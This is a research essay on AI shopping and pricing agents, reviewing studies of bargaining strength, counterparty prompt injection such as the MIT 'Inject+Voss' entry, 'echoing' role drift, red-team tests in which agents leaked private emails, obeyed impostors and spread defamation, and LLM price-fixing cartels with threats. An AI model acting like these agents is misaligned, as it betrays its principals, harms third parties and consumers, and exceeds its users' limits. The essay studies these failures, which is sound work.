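| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.11% | Baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.99% | About 2% more |
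| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.14% | About 2% more |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.08% | About 1% more |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.35% | About 14% less |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.09% | About 8% less |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.27% | About 7% less |

Sellers lost far more by using a weak agent than buyers did. The public retail price may be part of the reason. When two strong agents negotiated, they took only about 6% off that price, so a weak buyer that pays it in full is not much worse off. A weak seller can keep lowering its price to its cost, and sometimes below it. In Project Deal, where the used goods had no list price, the buyer's and the seller's models mattered about equally.

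The right-hand column shows the seller's revenue, and the effect on profit would be larger. Suppose a product retails at $100 and costs the seller $70. A 6.11% discount leaves a profit of $23.89, while a 17.35% discount leaves $12.65, which is 47% less. The percentages in that column also depend heavily on the houses, because the average payment in the baseline was about $1.4 million.

Getting a good price did not guarantee a good overall result. The model o3 was the strongest bargainer as both buyer and seller but closed fewer deals than average. GPT-4o-mini made the most profit per sale but lost many sales. GPT-4.1 earned the most in total, about 13 times as much as GPT-3.5, by balancing profit per sale against the number of sales. An agent that holds out for the highest price can drive buyers away, as the seller's agent did in the invented bike sale when it asked for $75 and lost half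 of them.

Some agents also broke the limits their users had set. Zhu and colleagues found that buyers' agents running on Qwen2.5-7B agreed to prices above the budget at a rate of 11.76%, and those running on GPT-3.5 at 6.25%. The best bargainer, o3, went over budget at a rate of 2.73%, compared with 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini, though a model that closes few deals has fewer chances to overspend. As sellers' agents, Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost at a rate of 7.91% and o4-mini at 0.31%.

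Agents overspent only when the user's budget was below the retail price, so the risk fell on the people with the least money. A payment limit enforced by ordinary code, like the $200 one in AP2, would have stopped those purchases. It would not have helped users whose agents paid too much within the budget.

When users had generous budgets, some agents revealed the budget early, despite instructions not to do so unless necessary. The seller's agent then aimed for that figure, and the buyer's agent sometimes accepted a price above retail. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini never did this.

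Across all the models, agents with larger budgets got smaller discounts, with a difference of nearly nine percentage points between the largest and smallest budgets. This may be partly because an agent with a budget well below retail can only close a deal at a steep discount. But Zhu and colleagues also saw agents with plenty of money accept the first price within their budget.

### Choosing among many sellers

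Zhu's agents each had one counterparty and could only haggle or walk away. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Microsoft, tested what happens when an agent must also choose whom to deal with. In their simulated marketplace, agents for synthetic customers look for Mexican restaurants and building contractors among synthetic businesses. A customer's agent might need a restaurant that serves agua fresca and empanadas and has free parking. It can search, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive proposals and pay.

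Bansal and colleagues judged the market by welfare, which reflects how much customers benefit from the deals their agents make. A cheap dinner adds little welfare if the customer wanted parking and the restaurant has none. Leading models came close to the best possible welfare only under ideal search conditions, and their results got sharply worse as the market grew.

Every model also strongly tended to accept the first proposal it received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. If that means the first restaurant to reply was 10 times as likely to get the order as a better rival, it would win 10 of every 11 orders between them, or 30 of every 31 if it was 30 times as likely.

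A longer list of search results does little for a customer whose agent takes the first proposal. Taking the first proposal also gives businesses a reason to invest in fast replies instead of better food. The agent in this case has stopped shopping too early, even though it is loyal and nobody has outbargained it.

Businesses' agents can also try to mislead a customer's agent. Bansal and colleagues tested for this and found vulnerabilities across models.

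### What better models would change

Someone who holds the faithful-agent view can fairly say that these agents all failed for lack of skill. An agent that reveals its budget, takes the first offer or spends money its user doesn't have is bad at its job, and developers can train a better one. Zhu's results partly support this, since the models that never paid above retail were mostly the more capable ones. Larger Qwen2.5 models also got better prices than smaller ones, both as buyers and as sellers.

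The models in the simulations are also old. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and Bansal's paper came out in October 2025, so particular faults, such as the preference for first proposals, may have become rarer. But Project Deal used Claude models released after Zhu's study and found the same price gap, and Project Swap found another advantage for stronger models nine months later. Haiku 4.5 still lost money to Opus 4.5, even though it is far more capable than GPT-3.5.

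Project Deal's own estimates help to explain why. Let *S* be 1 if the seller has Opus and 0 if the seller has Haiku, let *B* be the same for the buyer, and let *P*₀ be the price when both have Haiku. The expected price in dollars is then

$$P = P_0 + 2.68\,S - 2.45\,B$$

The price rises by $2.68 if only the seller upgrades to Opus and falls by $2.45 if only the buyer does. Each person therefore has a reason to get the stronger model whatever the other does, but if both upgrade, the price rises by only 23 cents, which is too little for an experiment of this size to distinguish from zero.

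How much better models can help depends on whether a weak agent wastes value or gives it to the other party. When an agent gets stuck in a pointless negotiation or picks a restaurant without parking, its user loses and nobody gains as much, so better models could reduce that waste for everyone. But if a buyer's agent pays $2.45 too much, the seller gains exactly what the buyer loses. Better models on both sides cannot give both a better price, and as long as one side has a stronger model, money will keep moving towards that side.

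More deals would benefit both sides, and Opus users completed about two more each than Haiku users. But each item could sell only once, so some of those deals may have come at the expense of Haiku users. The real run, where everyone had Opus, produced 186 deals, while the other three runs averaged about 199. One run is too few to tell, but I see no sign in these totals that better models increased the total number of deals.

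A stronger agent's advantage can still be small, because there may be a limit to how much skill helps in bargaining. In noughts and crosses, for example, two competent players always draw, even if one is much cleverer. Similarly, a brilliant sales agent can gain little from a buyer's agent that knows the usual price and can go to another shop. The evidence loosely fits this. In Zhu's simulation, where buyers knew the retail price, weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more than strong ones. In Project Deal's market for odd second-hand goods, the penalty for having a weaker agent was about an eighth of the mean price. The goods and models also differed between the two, so knowing the retail price may not fully explain the smaller penalty in Zhu's simulation.

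Users could also close the gap by paying for the better model, but this is easier for some than for others. If a stronger agent costs $80 a month more, the difference between Muse's two subscription prices, a user who saves $2.45 per purchase would have to buy 33 things a month to break even. A hotel chain with thousands of bookings could earn the money back in a day. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, lists greater inequality among the main risks of an economy in which agents trade with each other.

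The calculation changes for large purchases. Two per cent of a $40,000 car is $800, so a buyer would do well to pay for a month of the best agent available, if she knew it was better. The evidence on whether users notice a worse deal is therefore important here. People usually leave a bad estate agent because they hear what the neighbours got for their house. If users of weaker AI agents cannot see what they are losing, they have no reason to switch, and their suppliers have less reason to improve.

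### A trial that could settle it

Project Deal came close to the right experimental design. A better version would run on a real marketplace with strangers, honour the deals in every run, and randomly assign a strong or weak model to each buyer and seller. All four pairings of strong and weak models would then negotiate with real money at stake, whereas the MIT competition's negotiations were only practice.

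Before the agents started, each buyer would privately state the most she would pay, *b*, and each seller the least he would accept, *s*. For a deal at price *p*, the seller's share of the gain is

$$\frac{p - s}{b - s}$$

If the buyer would pay up to $80 (*b*) for a bike and the seller would accept as little as $30 (*s*), a sale at $65 gives the seller 70% of the gain, and a sale at $38 gives him 16%. Unlike the price, the seller's share allows a fair comparison between a bike and a bag of ping-pong balls. The researchers could also use the same records to find every sale that should have happened but didn't, and so separate money that changed hands from value that nobody got.

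The trial would have to be larger than Project Deal, whose 782 deals over four runs were enough to detect a difference of $2.45. Detecting half that difference with the same confidence would take roughly four times as many deals, or about 3,100. The researchers would then repeat the trial with each new generation of models, pairing that generation's best available model with a cheap one.

If the advantage shrank towards zero over several generations while the cheap models remained clearly weaker on other tasks, bargaining would have a ceiling and the faithful-agent view would be right about prices. A lasting advantage would support the interaction view. Some of the markets could also publish past prices, or follow bargaining rules like the ones Anthropic is considering, to test the institutional view.

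The trial should also test whether users of the weak model notice when they get worse deals, without asking them to rate anything. After a month, one group of these users would see only their own deals and could pay a few dollars to switch to the strong model. A second group would get the same offer and also see what users of the strong model had paid for similar goods. If many more people in the second group switched, the first group had been losing money without knowing it.

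## Does an agent stay loyal when the other side's agent is talking to it?

Project Deal measured how well an agent bargains for its user. It gives less evidence about whether an agent under pressure keeps working for the user at all. An agent can stop doing so because the model that is supposed to represent the user also reads everything the other side's agent writes.

### How the other side's words reach the model

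A language model reads its input as one long sequence of text. For a shopping agent, that might be standing instructions from the agent's supplier, then the user's request and her $200 limit, then the sales agent's messages. The model bases its next message on all of it and has no separate channel for commands. Ordinary software keeps commands and data apart, so a payment program won't issue refunds because a customer's name field contains the words "refund everyone".

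Developers label each passage with its sender and train models to give a principal's instructions more weight than a stranger's. But the model processes the labels as text too, and it learns from examples how much weight to give them. No separate code enforces the principal's priority. For this reason, *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) calls prompt injection a structural feature of such agents rather than a fixable bug.

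A counterparty's agent that attempts an injection can read the reply, change its wording and try again, whereas the text of a hostile web page usually stays the same however the target agent responds. The counterparty's agent also has an obvious reason to try, since the buyer's limit may be in the text that the buyer's agent is reading.

The other side's agent can also influence the buyer's agent without attacking it. If the shoe shop's agent truthfully writes that last season's pair has the same sole as the new one, it is persuading honestly. If it invents another customer who is about to take the last pair, it is bluffing. In both cases it offers a reason, and the buyer's agent can decide how much weight to give it. A prompt injection offers no reason and works because the buyer's agent mistakes the shop's text for orders from its own side.

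A useful way to tell a bluff from an injection is to ask whether the message would still work on an agent that kept track of who wrote it. A bluff about low stock might, because shops do sometimes run out of shoes, but an injection should fail because a shop has no authority over the buyer's agent. An agent therefore needs to keep track of who is speaking to resist injections, and it also needs good judgement about shops to resist bluffs.

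### A tournament of written instructions

In February 2025, researchers at MIT invited people from around the world to build negotiating agents, then had the agents negotiate with each other. The first version of their paper, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), described about 120,000 negotiations. The version published in 2026 covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). The detailed results below come from the first version unless otherwise stated.

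Entrants wrote a prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary language, rather than code, and the organisers combined it with the facts of each scenario. Every agent ran on the same small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini. Entrants practised on the sale of a used lamp, found out how their agents did in an unfamiliar sale of a table, and then had five days to test and submit a final prompt. In the final round, every agent met every other agent in three scenarios: the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The deals were simulated, but people designed the agents and competed for prizes.

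The organisers scored agents on the value they won for themselves, the deal's total value to both sides, the impression they left on the other agent, and speed. To study style, Vaccaro and colleagues had another model rate each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warm agents reached deals more often, and in the rental and job scenarios they earned more points overall. In negotiations that ended in a deal, though, warm agents earned fewer points and dominant agents earned more. Entrants chose their own styles, so people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better prompts in other ways.

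MIT Sloan describes two entries that show the difference. "The Art of the Deal" was told to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, and other agents often walked away from it. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport above all, then use what it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal. It did well at reaching deals, gaining value for itself and leaving a good impression.

Walking away from a ruthless agent is not always loyal. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $80 for a chair and a rude seller's agent will not go below $75. If the buyer's agent leaves because of the rudeness, the buyer misses a deal worth $5 to her. She might give up $5 for her dignity, but her agent should not assume that she would. The published results do not show how many of these failed negotiations could have ended in a worthwhile deal, so some of the agents that walked away may have been right to reject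 the price.

The entry most relevant to loyalty, "Inject+Voss", sent messages containing text that other agents treated as an instruction, and they revealed bargaining positions they should have kept private. It then used a question borrowed from the negotiation author Chris Voss to push back on any offer worse than those positions. In the first version of the results, it won more value for itself than any other entry. Its author reported working for a company that supplies AI negotiation to large corporations.

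The invented bike sale shows how much such a leak can be worth. The seller would accept $50, and her agent knew only that the buyer's limit was between $50 and $100, so it asked for $75 and sold half the time. If it had first learned the limit from the buyer's agent, it could have asked for almost exactly that amount and sold every time.

| | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Total |
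|---|---|---|---|
| Limit stays private | $12.50 | $6.25 | $18.75 |
| Limit leaks | $25.00 | $0 | $25.00 |

The leak doubles the seller's gain and leaves the buyer with nothing. It also raises the total gain, because no worthwhile sale falls through. Judged only by total value, the leak is an improvement, even though the buyer's agent did not do what the buyer wanted.

Inject+Voss did not win the competition overall, because the scoring also counted the other agents' ratings, which placed it in the bottom 4% of entries. This suggests a principal could learn something by asking her agent afterwards how the negotiation went. But the low ratings may reflect the pressure more than the leak, and they came too late to change the price.

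The overall winner, "NegoMate", analysed its role, priorities and walk-away point before negotiating, and its prompt included safeguards to keep that analysis from its opponents. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for its own gains. Its opponents' ratings put it in the 97th percentile, so guarding its plans evidently didn't make it unpleasant to deal with.

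Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that AI negotiators "can be exploited in ways humans cannot be exploited." Walsh writes that a person would probably recognise a request for private information as inappropriate, whereas developers design language models to follow instructions. The choice of model may have made this worse. Vaccaro and colleagues picked GPT-4o-mini partly because it followed prompts more faithfully than other OpenAI models in pilot tests, and a model that readily follows its own side's instructions may also follow an opponent's.

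### When two agreeable agents talk

An agent can also stop representing its principal without being attacked. Salesforce's *The A2A Semantic Layer* illustrates this with a customer whose new dress shoes pinch. Her agent asks for a full refund. The retailer's agent mentions a 15% restocking fee, and her agent calls the fee reasonable, then too low. The agents finally agree that she should keep the shoes and pay 25%. Adam Earle, who leads the Salesforce team that studies this behaviour, attributes it to training that makes models helpful and sycophantic, so that two of them in conversation keep agreeing with each other.

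The shoe story exaggerates for effect, and Salesforce sells agent software, but the company's researchers have also measured the problem. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) defines echoing as a failure in which an agent abandons its assigned role and takes on its conversation partner's. For example, a customer's agent might start to speak or decide like a hotel clerk.

The researchers simulated hotel bookings, car sales and supply purchases. Each agent had its own instructions, tools and private description of a good result, and the two exchanged only written messages. The researchers combined 22 versions of the customer's agent with three versions of the seller's agent and ran more than 2,500 conversations, with up to about 12 turns per agent. They then used GPT-4o to check whether either agent had left its role in each conversation that ended in a deal. On a sample of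 150 conversations, GPT-4o's results matched those of human reviewers 91.1% of the time.

| Customer agent's model | Echoing rate across the three kinds of deal |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% to 73% |
| GPT-4o | 17% (supplies), 25% (hotels), 58% (cars) |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% to 13% |
| GPT-5 | 2% to 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% on average |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% on average |

These rates measure how often agents left their role, not how much money customers lost. One message in a hotel clerk's voice may cost the customer nothing if the agent then books the right room at the right price. But deal completion, the usual measure of success, would miss even the expensive cases, because about 93% of all the conversations ended in a completed deal.

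Echoing affected customers' agents more than sellers' agents. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that models may have seen more examples of business roles in training. If so, the weakness mainly affects consumers. Echoing tended to appear late, at turn 7.6 on average. Longer negotiations over cars or contracts may therefore be riskier than the bike sale in Project Deal, where Rowan's and Celine's agents settled the price in two or three messages each.

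The obvious remedies had limited success. Models that reasoned before answering echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for those that did not, and increasing the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. Telling the customer's agent that it represented only the customer, and had no responsibility for the hotel's revenue, did not eliminate echoing in the models prone to it. Reminding agents of their roles every few turns made the conversations disorderly.

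A change to the message format worked better. The researchers required each agent to state its role in one field and write its message in another, and passed only the message to the other side. Echoing fell to about 9%. This figure isn't comparable with the 70% rate, because they tested the change only on GPT and Claude Sonnet models and not on the Gemini models, which included the one with the highest rate.

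In these conversations, the customer's agent can start to favor the hotel even when it correctly identifies the other party as a hotel and no message contains a lie or is disguised as an order. A filter for injected instructions would not block such messages.

### Two weeks with six agents

In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues gave six agents email accounts, chat, long-term memory and control of their own computers, and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the free software behind many of the accounts on Moltbook. Two agents, Doug and Mira, used Claude Opus 4.6. The other four, Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn, used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each agent had an owner who could change its settings, but other people could also write to it.

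This was an experiment on working systems, not a commercial deployment. OpenClaw's security advice is that its agents are not meant for several users, and the researchers deliberately ignored that advice. They wanted to show that certain failures could happen, so they reported no failure rates. Most of the strangers who wrote to the agents were humans, so this is indirect evidence about dealings between agents, but a counterparty's agent could have sent the same messages.

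#### Obeying a stranger

A researcher called Aditya told Ash, an AI agent he did not own, that he had an urgent problem with a lost email and asked for a list of recent messages. Ash sent him 124 records, mostly unrelated to him, and later the full text of nine unrelated emails. Aditya blamed Ash for a privacy failure, said time was short and described exactly what file he wanted, but he did not pretend to be Ash's owner.

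Jarvis, an AI agent, worked for a fictional owner whose emails the researchers had filled with made-up personal details. It refused a direct request for the owner's Social Security number, but when asked for the whole email containing it, Jarvis disclosed the number along with bank and medical details. Jarvis seems to have recognised that the direct request was suspicious without working out what sharing the email would reveal. A shopping agent could make the same mistake by refusing to state its user's price limit but forwarding a note that contained it.

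Appeals to guilt also won concessions from Ash. Ash had published researchers' names without their permission, and one of them, Alex, complained. Ash apologised and offered to remove his name. He rejected that and each later offer as inadequate, until Ash had deleted names from its memory and agreed to leave the server. When Ash's owner, Chris, then told it that the server was its own, Ash agreed at once to stay. Chris could undo the agreement with one message because he was watching. Project Deal's agents traded without anyone's approval, and someone whose agent trades that way might learn of such a concession only after the deal.

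#### Mistaking an identity

In another test, a researcher changed their display name to Chris's. In a channel where Ash had already dealt with the researcher, it checked the account's permanent number and refused to obey, but in a new private channel it accepted the name. The researcher then got Ash to delete its memory and instructions, change its name and give someone else administrative control.

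Ash was right to obey Chris, but it applied that rule to the wrong person. The permanent number would have shown in both channels whether the person was Chris, but Ash did not carry its suspicion from one to the other. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's number into the agent's instructions, although this works only where such a number exists. An agent that deals with strangers on many platforms would need some other proof of identity.

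Flux confused itself without an impostor. It mistook its own messages in a shared channel for those of a second Flux and began posting its source code to compare the two. Ash correctly diagnosed the mistake but did not step in, and Flux took about six minutes to sort it out.

#### Passing bad instructions on

A researcher named Negev persuaded an agent, Ash, to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to it in memory. Negev could still edit the document, and later added special days on which agents were to behave unusually. Ash refused about half the time, but gave in after Negev reworded the instructions. It tried to make Flux shut down by sending it manipulative emails, and it removed people from the server. It also shared the link with Jarvis without being asked, which gave Negev a way to reach a second agent without writing to it.

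In a later test, a researcher posing as Chris gave Ash a false and defamatory warning about a named person and told it to spread the warning widely. Ash emailed the warning to its contacts, some of whom might have ignored it from a stranger but believed it from an agent they had dealt with before.

#### Attempts that failed

The agents also resisted many attempts to manipulate them. One decoded the hidden text in a malicious notice, recognised it as an attempt to steal data, and refused to spread the notice to other agents. It also rejected instructions inside an image and more than 14 variations on false claims of authority. Doug warned Mira that a researcher was making the same suspicious file requests to both of them, and Mira said it would stop complying. The researchers found no lasting record of that decision in Mira's memory, so Mira may not have remembered it after the conversation.

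In another case, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claimed to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts. Both agents correctly refused to believe it. But they checked by messaging Andy's chat account to ask whether he still controlled it, and an impostor would also have said yes. If the story had been true, the agents would have shut out their real owner and kept obeying the impostor.

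### Does the one-overseer definition already condemn these failures?

In the strict form of the one-overseer problem, the agent must do what its principal wants, while in Christiano's form it must only try to. The table uses both forms.

| Case | Did the agent do what its principal wanted? | Was it trying to? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents revealed private positions to Inject+Voss | No | Perhaps, if they took the request for their own side's |
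| Customers' agents took the seller's part | No | Apparently not, once they had switched roles |
| Ash sent emails to Aditya | No | Doubtful, since he never claimed to be the owner |
| Ash obeyed the false Chris | No | Yes, as far as its behaviour shows |
| Ash followed Negev's constitution | No | Unclear, since it refused about half the time |
| Doug and Mira rejected the false Andy | Yes | Yes, though their check was worthless |

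Every failure in the table is wrong under the strict form of the faithful-agent view. The buyer did not want her limit revealed, and Chris did not want a stranger to erase his agent's memory. We can see what went wrong without a theory of markets or of what two agents owe each other. This is good evidence for the view, and stronger than the evidence on prices, where one user could lose even if both agents did their jobs.

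The right-hand column affects which repair would work. If Ash was trying to serve Chris but mistook someone else for him, it needs a reliable way to identify Chris. If a customer's agent has started to care about the hotel's revenue, proof of who is speaking won't help, because the agent may already know. Shapira and colleagues say that these agents have no explicit "stakeholder model", meaning a consistent picture of whom an agent serves, whom it is dealing with and what it owes each of them. The one-overseer definition covers only the first of these.

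Identifying the principal still leaves the question of how far to believe everyone else. Suppose a hotel's agent says that only one room is left and that the guest's agent has to take it now for $150. If this is true and the agent waits, the guest will have to use a worse hotel, at a cost to her of $60. If it is false and the agent books at once, she will pay $20 more than necessary. Let *q* be the probability that the claim is true. A loyal agent should book at once if

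$$60q > 20(1-q), \quad \text{that is, if } q > \tfrac{1}{4}$$

The guest's wishes determine the $60 and the $20, but *q* depends on how often hotels' agents tell the truth. A skilled agent could estimate *q* from experience, just as a human assistant learns which salespeople to believe, and the company that supplies the agent could pool the experience of thousands of guests. This is the best reply available to defenders of the faithful-agent view, and it would be enough if conditions were stable.

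But the hotel can adjust to what guests' agents believe. Suppose one booking in ten is for the last room, and the hotel's agent always says so when it is. The hotel's agent can also make the claim falsely in a third of the other nine cases, or three bookings in ten. The claim is then true one in four times that a guest's agent hears it, which is exactly the point at which believing it is no worse than ignoring it. Even a truthful warning is then worthless to every guest, although their agents are loyal and have accurate estimates.

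An agent can learn from "What the principal wants" what it stands to gain or lose by trusting a stranger. That does not make the stranger more honest, and the agent can do little about that alone. A hotel would have a reason to claim less often that a room is its last if it lost money or customers whenever someone caught it lying, but that penalty has to come from outside the conversation. Signed proof of authority could settle the simpler question of who may commit whom to a deal, but it would not show whether the room was really the last.

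A policy of distrusting everyone would have protected the agents that met Inject+Voss, but it would also make an agent ignore a true warning that a shoe runs small. Doug and Mira adopted a similar policy and happened to be right. Whether it is the best policy depends on how often strangers lie and what a principal loses when its agent ignores the honest ones. The answer may differ between a chat server full of researchers trying to cause trouble and a marketplace with verified sellers.

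### Newer models and newer attacks

All three studies tested models that now have successors, so none measures how well the latest agents resist influence. They show some signs of improvement. GPT-5 echoed far less than GPT-4o in the same simulated deals. Many of the crude injections in the two-week experiment failed outright, and newer models did better in Anthropic's test with an unreliable source.

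However, the small Llama model echoed much less than the more capable Gemini 2.5 Flash, and extra reasoning barely helped, so the kind of training seems to matter as well as capability. The two-week experiment is also a poor comparison of models because the researchers did not give every agent the same tests. Its most damaging failures involved Ash and Jarvis, which ran on Kimi K2.5, but Claude-based Mira also carried out file commands for strangers. In Magentic Marketplace, Bansal and colleagues tried the same kinds of manipulation on several models. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt, while GPT-4o was highly vulnerable to prompt injection.

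An agent that rarely fails may still be unsafe. If 400 prompt injection attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, at 95% confidence. A hotel chain that used the same trick on 10,000 guests' agents might learn the spending limits of up to 75 guests, at almost no cost. A success rate that low would seldom be worth the effort for a human con artist, who has to spend time on each victim.

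Researchers could build a more conclusive test on the MIT competition because, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out, others can run the prompts it collected on different models. They could repeat the tournament with each new generation of models, once with the old prompts and once with new ones from entrants given time and prize money to find new weaknesses. If both sets of prompts became steadily less effective, manipulation would look like a defect that developers are fixing. If only the old prompts stopped working, it would look like a contest, as the interaction view predicts.

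The trial should measure how much money the buyer gains, as well as leaks and changes of role. Each pair of agents could negotiate the same deal twice, once in free text and once by exchanging only prices. The difference in the buyer's gain would show how much the conversation helped or hurt her. It might well help, since free text lets agents discover that one side cares about the date and the other about the price.

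Tests should also include some counterparties that tell the truth. An agent that ignored every message would score perfectly on prompt injection and would never slip into the role of the hotel's clerk, but it would also miss the last room when the hotel truthfully said only one was left. Researchers could vary the share of honest sellers without telling the agents and see whether the agents' trust rose and fell with it.

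## Can agents that each follow instructions produce a result nobody wanted?

Suppose the agent shopping for running shoes resists every trick, keeps the user's $200 limit private and checks every shop that stocks the pair. It will still pay $200 if every shop charges $200. Sellers can keep prices that high without an explicit agreement, just by reacting to one another. Economists call this tacit collusion, and each seller's agent may be serving its own principal well when it takes part.

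### When a high price can last

Imagine that three shops sell the same shoes, which cost each of them $140, and that all three charge $200. They have 30 customers a day in total, so each shop sells ten pairs and makes a daily profit of $600. A shop that cut its price to $199 would get all 30 customers and make $1,770 that day. If the other two then cut their prices to $140 and kept them there, no shop would make a profit from the next day on, so the first shop would have given up $600 a day for a single day's profit of $1,770.

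Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, derive the general condition. Let *n* identical sellers share a total profit of π in each period. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight a seller puts on a dollar in the next period compared with a dollar now. A seller that undercuts the others very slightly takes the whole of π once and gets nothing afterwards. Keeping to the high price is at least as good if

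$$\frac{\pi}{n}\left(1+\delta+\delta^2+\dots\right) = \frac{\pi}{n(1-\delta)} \ge \pi, \quad \text{that is, if } \delta \ge 1-\frac{1}{n}$$

The threshold is 0.50 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.875 for eight. With more sellers, each has a smaller share to protect and more to gain by taking everyone else's, so each has to care more about the future.

These thresholds are easier to meet than they look. If δ depends only on the interest rate, eight sellers can sustain the high price as long as the rate is below about 14% per period, and a period is one day if prices are set daily. Slow reactions hardly change this. If the other sellers take *T* periods to respond to a price cut, the condition becomes δ^*T* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. At an interest rate of 5% a year, eight sellers could sustain the price even if the others took two and a half years to respond.

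Many markets with eight sellers are still competitive, so something other than impatience must usually prevent collusion. The formula assumes identical goods and costs, steady demand, no new sellers and no known last period. It also assumes that everyone sees a price cut and that the other sellers punish it. Above all, it assumes that the sellers have already settled on a price. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that economic theory shows which outcomes can last but offers little guidance on which one a given industry will reach.

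Software could help meet several of these conditions. A pricing agent can check its rivals' websites every minute and respond to a price cut immediately. Eight copies of one model might also arrive at the same idea of the right price without communicating, because they tend to reason alike, whereas eight human managers may never do so.

Software could also make collusion harder. If agents make it cheap to open a shop, new sellers will compete away the profit. Suppose each later period brings a 50% chance that a newcomer sells at cost for that period. The threshold for three sellers rises from 0.67 to 0.80.

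Haggling may help buyers too. If a shop lists the shoes at $200 but its sales agent privately accepts $184, the other shops notice only that they have lost a customer, and they can't tell whether a rival cheated or demand fell. Ivaldi and colleagues show that collusion in such a market is harder to sustain and needs occasional price wars to deter cheating. Agents that post public prices are therefore more likely to collude than agents that bargain in private, like Rowan's and Celine's.

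### What pricing agents did in experiments

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), an early study of language models, tested two GPT-4 agents that set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own firm's sales and profit, and wrote plans for itself to read in the next period. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was software. The agents could not send messages.

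The two products in this simulation differ slightly, so even competing firms charge more than cost. If a unit costs $1, the competitive price is about $1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge about $1.92. At the monopoly price, the firms together earn about 50% more than at the competitive price, and buyers get 23% fewer units.

Fish and colleagues gave pricing agents two sets of instructions, and both led to prices above the competitive level. One set repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. It led to the higher prices, sometimes higher than a monopolist would charge, and to profits close to the maximum. A shop owner who had never thought about collusion could easily write these instructions. The other set reminded the agent that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, and it led to lower prices.

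The agents also behaved roughly as the formula requires. When one cut its price, the other tended to cut too, and the response faded over several periods. To test whether worry about price wars helped cause the high prices, Fish and colleagues reset simulations to an earlier point and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, so this worry is probably one cause among several.

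Fish and colleagues collected their main data in December 2023 and January 2024 with GPT-4, which is now very old. In the August 2026 version of the paper, they report that the results also hold with GPT-5.2. Better reasoning has evidently not made agents more competitive, and perhaps we shouldn't expect it to, since the high price is more profitable.

Collusion is easiest between two sellers. Anthropic's August 2026 account of multi-agent experiments describes a similar pricing game with three to eight Claude agents. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, one agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny on a public listings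 board.

Identical prices don't prove collusion, because fully competitive sellers of identical goods would also all charge the same price, equal to their cost. The messages are much clearer evidence. Anthropic calls the price matching collusion, but doesn't report how far above the wholesale price the agents settled, or whether colluding was harder for eight agents than for three, as the formula predicts.

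Comparing prices could also miss collusion. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several goods and chose quantities instead of prices divided the market between them. If one seller keeps to running shoes and another to boots, there may be no rival price to compare. Similarly, one of Anthropic's agents suggested coordinating "who covers which niches".

Agents may collude even where game theory predicts they won't. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, every model tested used a message channel to agree on minimum prices in simulated auctions that lasted only eight rounds. In theory, a known last round should prevent such agreements, because nobody can punish a price cut in that round and so every seller should cut. Sellers then have no reason to keep prices up in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

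### Cartels among simulated vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models run businesses, has the longest-running simulation of this kind. In its Vending-Bench Arena, several models each run a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year and can email, trade with and pay one another. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel there and that the price of bottled water had risen to $3.

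Later Claude models also colluded on prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes a run in which Opus 4.8 considered whether a competitor might report it for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed collusion, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened other agents with a price war if they broke the agreement. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In separate business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

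Training seems to affect how readily a model does this. Anderson writes that Anthropic traced the cartels, lies and threats in the Arena to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents. He adds that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, but Andon Labs' account of that model suggests that the price-fixing, at least, did not. If a developer could remove the behaviour completely by changing one model's training, that would support the faithful-agent view's focus on repairing individual agents, although the seller's own wishes would not have required the repair.

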